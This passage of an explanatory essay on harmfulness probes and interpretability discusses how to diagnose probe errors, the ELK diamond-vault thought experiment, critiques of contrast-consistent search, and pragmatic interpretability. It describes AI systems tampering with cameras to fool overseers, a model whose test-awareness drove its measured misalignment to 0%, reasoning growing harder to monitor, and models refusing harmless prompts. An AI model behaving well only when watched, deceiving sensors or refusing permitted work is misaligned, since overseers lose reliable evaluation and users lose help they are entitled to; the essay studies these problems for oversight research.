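If the model lacks a fact, the team should supply it in the prompt or through further training. The team should leave the probe alone, since it was reading the model correctly. To check that the model has learned the fact and not just the verdict on one prompt, the team can write new prompts that depend on the same fact. For example, if the fact is that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed, the model should also object to pouring both into one bucket for storage.

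If the model has a different concept, the team can try to translate it into ours. This works when the model's variables together determine the human label, as they do for the colour of an Othello disc. The team can't translate "contains violent vocabulary" into "harmful", because that concept has the same value for killing a process and killing a neighbour. Adding a second variable, whether the target is a person, would separate those two but still miss the politely worded fraud.

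Translation also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If the model keeps refusing harmless prompts, the team has to train it towards the human concept, using examples from several subjects and holding one subject back to test whether the training generalises. Training a model against a probe can change what the probe measures, so the training signal should come from another source.

If the model has no stable concept, the team should stop relying on a single score. It could use separate probes for narrower properties, or trust the probe only in settings where it has passed tests. For example, if a probe works on single questions but its scores reverse during role-play, the team shouldn't use it for decisions during role-play and would have to rely on the model's outputs or a second classifier instead.

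### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a probe flags 160 of 200 new prompts that sound violent but are harmless. If the model also treats those 160 prompts as harmful and refuses them, the probe is reading the model correctly. If the model answers all 200, the probe is wrong. The table shows what two possible responses to this result would do in each case.

| Real cause | Retrain the probe on human labels | Train the model to treat the prompts as harmless |
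|---|---|---|
| The probe misreads the model | False alarms should fall | The model already answered the prompts, and the probe may still flag them |
| The model has a different concept | The probe agrees with people but no longer shows how the model classifies the prompts | Needless refusals should fall if the training generalises |

Suppose the team retrains the probe, which then flags only 10 of the 200 prompts. If the model was answering all 200, the team has removed 150 false alarms. If the model was refusing 160, it still refuses them, and the new probe is wrong about refusals on at least 150 prompts, whereas the old probe got none wrong.

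The greater danger with a model whose concept of harm differs from ours is that it may fail to recognise some harmful requests. For example, a model whose concept tracks violent vocabulary may help with politely worded fraud. A probe retrained on human labels could still flag the fraud by using other information in the activations, such as the topic, which would make it useful for filtering incoming requests. But an overseer who took the probe's high score as the model's own view would wrongly conclude that the model recognises the fraud as harmful.

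Whether retraining is a mistake therefore depends on what the probe is for. A probe used to screen requests should match careful human labels, even if the model's concept differs, while one used to predict the model's behaviour should match the model's concept. A team that needs both can keep two probes, one trained on human labels and one on the model's judgements.

The opposite mistake is to treat a probe error as a difference in concept. The team then tries to correct a value the model doesn't have, and the training might make the model less careful about real threats that use the same words. The faulty probe also stays in use, and if it was responding to violent wording, it is still missing the fraud. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A confident report that a model has a strange idea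 of harm would be an example.

The other causes are just as easy to confuse. If the labels are wrong, training the model to match them teaches it the annotators' mistakes. If the model lacks a fact, training it on the disputed prompts may correct its verdicts there without teaching it the fact it needs for other prompts.

A team that can't be sure can still compare the expected costs. Let q be the chance that the model really has a different concept, C₁ the cost of hiding this by retraining the probe, and C₂ the cost of training the model when only the probe was at fault. Retraining the probe is the better bet when

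qC₁ < (1 − q)C₂, or q < C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

If hiding a real divergence would be four times as bad as a needless training run, the team should retrain the probe only if the probability that the model's concept differs from ours is below one fifth. These harms are hard to estimate, but the calculation shows why a team shouldn't retrain by default just because probe errors are common. It is often better to run one more experiment first to distinguish the most likely explanations.

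### What the model knows and what a person would say

Human labels create a deeper problem when the model knows something that the annotators don't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted footage people like.

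Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict this footage accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal computation, and a probe is a very simple reporter.

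People can label only the cases they understand, so the training data might come from a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and expresses it in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions.

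The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice. In that case, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

This is a form of aliasing that is particularly hard to break. Jayabahu could break the aliasing between the truth and the prescribed answer by adding trials on which they differed, because the secret value was known. In the vault, nobody can correctly label the cases that would separate the two reporters.

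Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because the human simulator copies them. Suppose annotators mislabel 20 of 1,000 training examples, and each reporter gives a probability of 0.99 to its answers. The simulator matches every label, so its total −log p penalty is about 10. The translator's penalty is about 102, about 92 of which comes from the 20 mislabelled examples, which it answers correctly. Training would therefore strongly favour the simulator.

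A harmfulness probe could fail in the same way. Suppose a user asks how to combine two cleaning products. The model has learned that the mixture releases toxic gas, but the annotators don't know this and label the request harmless. A direct translator would flag the request, but a probe that had learned to predict annotators wouldn't. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself, but it may not need to, because language models learn by predicting human writing and their activations may already encode what people would say.

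The example also shows that an overseer could want to know three things: what the model treats as harmful, what people would call harmful if they knew what the model knows, and what people call harmful when they read the prompt. The tracked variable M is the first, and the direct translator gives the second. If a model tracks violent vocabulary, a perfect probe for M flags the Python prompt, but a direct translator doesn't.

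Translating a model's concepts into ours may be difficult even without any deception. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A short program could translate in that case, but other differences might be much harder to translate. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world to a human's.

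The obvious remedy is to give the annotators better evidence, such as more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough AI might find plans that fool every sensor. Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator might give the same reassuring answer whatever was happening. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, then describes some situation that fits the footage. Its answers would vary widely but would be no more honest.

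Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so a counterexample that is merely possible is enough to reject a method. A team with an actual probe can ask whether the probe is more likely to be reading what the model knows or predicting what people would say. The team could train the probe on labels from lay people, check that the model knows the relevant chemistry, and then test the probe on chemistry questions whose danger only chemists would notice. If the probe's answers match the chemists', it is using information that the lay annotators lacked, but if they match the lay annotators', it may be predicting what people would say. The team can run this test only on questions that some person can answer.

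### Consistency as a substitute for labels

If human labels cause the trouble, a natural idea is to train a probe without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and gives both texts to the model. A probe assigns a probability of being true to each text, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

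[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise a probe could give 0.5 to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that any yes/no property of a question can fit this pattern perfectly, although the hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would. Let h be a property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. In this example, the probe gets the lowest possible penalty by answering "Yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

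The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they gave a model film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The consistency method was meant to detect whether a review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

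In a more realistic experiment, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general position but not her individual answers. On texts about companies, almost half of the consistency probes still learned her opinion, though they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

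With the original prompts, the method recovered the correct answers well, as its inventors had reported. But Farquhar and colleagues found that standard methods that look for the largest differences among activations gave similar results, which suggests that the consistency rule contributed little. The method seems to find whatever feature is most prominent. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* reports a case in which the feature it found wasn't truth. On simple facts and their negations, consistency probes for a LLaMA model achieved a low penalty but were right only 50% to 57% of the time.

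The probabilities are also hard to interpret. A probe that gives 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.4 to "No" is consistent but has a penalty of 0.16. Changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the penalty to 0.0001, however unsure the model was. A score near 0 or 1 from this method therefore doesn't show that the model was confident.

For harm, the team might pair "This request is harmful" with "This request is harmless". A probe that tracked "sounds violent" or "the model is about to refuse" would satisfy the consistency rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, and in particular to fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

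Some newer methods that don't use labels, such as natural language autoencoders, don't use the consistency rule. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built harm detectors from a model's individual neurons, chosen by what activated them and what they added to the output. These detectors generally beat keyword searches but were usually weaker than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because the neurons miss information, or because the classifiers agree with people in cases where the model doesn't. The method also relies on human concepts, because a person or another AI has to decide which neurons look relevant to harm.

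### Judging a monitor by its results

An overseer could take the pragmatic view that the diagnosis matters little, because a monitor only needs to predict bad outcomes, whatever it measures. On this view, a probe that detects violent wording would be a good harm monitor if it caught enough harm at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The best-known case for pragmatism in this field is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues. They gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now judge methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tests on today's models that stand in for a longer-term goal. For example, they had expected probes built from interpretable features to cope better with new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. This would have been hard to learn by measuring how well the features reconstructed activations.

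Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, calculated from a single pair of prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little of the model's internals, but the edit still exposed a fault in the tests.

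The example supports the pragmatic view but also shows why diagnosis matters. The 0% score was excellent, but the test had stopped measuring alignment, and the researchers found this fault only by asking what the test measured. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but fail on strategic deception.

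Changing conditions can expose the same weakness in a harm probe. Suppose a probe detects violent wording. It catches 95% of harmful requests that sound violent and 10% of those that don't. If a share v of harmful requests sound violent, it catches

0.95v + 0.10(1 − v)

of them overall. When v is 0.9, that is 86.5%. If users learn to phrase their requests politely and v falls to 0.3, the probe catches only 35.5%, although neither the probe nor the model has changed. A probe that detected harm itself would be less vulnerable.

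Continuing to test the probe on fresh traffic, as a pragmatist might suggest, is a good approach when people can recognise harm once they look for it. But when they can't judge the outcome, as with the camera in the vault, fresh labels repeat the same mistakes, and a probe that predicts people's reactions passes every test. In that case, the operator would need tests with answers fixed in advance. Google DeepMind's post describes one in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it.

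Anthropic has made a similar change of direction. Lindsey writes that its interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence, both for Claude and for other companies' models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking", so a monitor that predicts trouble without showing its cause would be of limited use.

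Critics worry that short-term targets will crowd out understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that when researchers have to beat simpler methods on a metric, only work that does so survives. In the forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their work would prove useful. Another replies that most progress comes from incremental approaches. The dispute is mainly about how researchers should spend their time. For a probe already in use, the case for diagnosis is strongest where conditions are likely to change or people can't check the outcome.

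### Agreeing on concepts before values

A wrong diagnosis can also lead a team to correct a model's values when the problem is its concepts. Rane and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. So someone who infers another person's values from their actions can get those values systematically wrong if they don't allow for different concepts. For example, if a driver takes the long way home because she doesn't know about a shortcut, an observer who assumes she knows about it may conclude that she likes the scenery.

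An overseer could make this mistake about a model that refuses the Python prompt. If the overseer assumes that the model shares the human concept of harm, they might conclude that it gives too much weight to caution and too little to usefulness. Suppose the model assigns an internal harm score of 0.8 to each of 100 real threats and 100 harmless questions that sound violent, and refuses anything above 0.5. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 to make the model less cautious would end all 100 needless refusals, but it would also make the model answer all 100 threats. No cutoff can separate the two groups while their scores are the same, so the team has to correct the concept first.

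Deciding whose concept the model should learn is harder. Annotators often disagree about harm even when they interpret a text the same way. Some of this disagreement is about values, because it is partly a moral question whether serious offence counts as harm, or how far adults may put themselves at risk. A team therefore can't fully settle the concept of harm before considering values.

Overseers can separate out the more factual parts of a concept like harm, such as what an answer would enable someone to do, who might get hurt and how likely that is. People can often check a model's grasp of these without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. A hospital's training service and a children's homework app could then use the same model but set different rules for a question about self-harm.

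The team should also compare the model with individual annotators before calling its concept different from ours. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a class of prompts and the model's judgments consistently match those of the 40%, it may share those people's concept of harm. Training it towards the majority would mean deciding whose view the system should follow, and the team would have to make that decision even with better probes.
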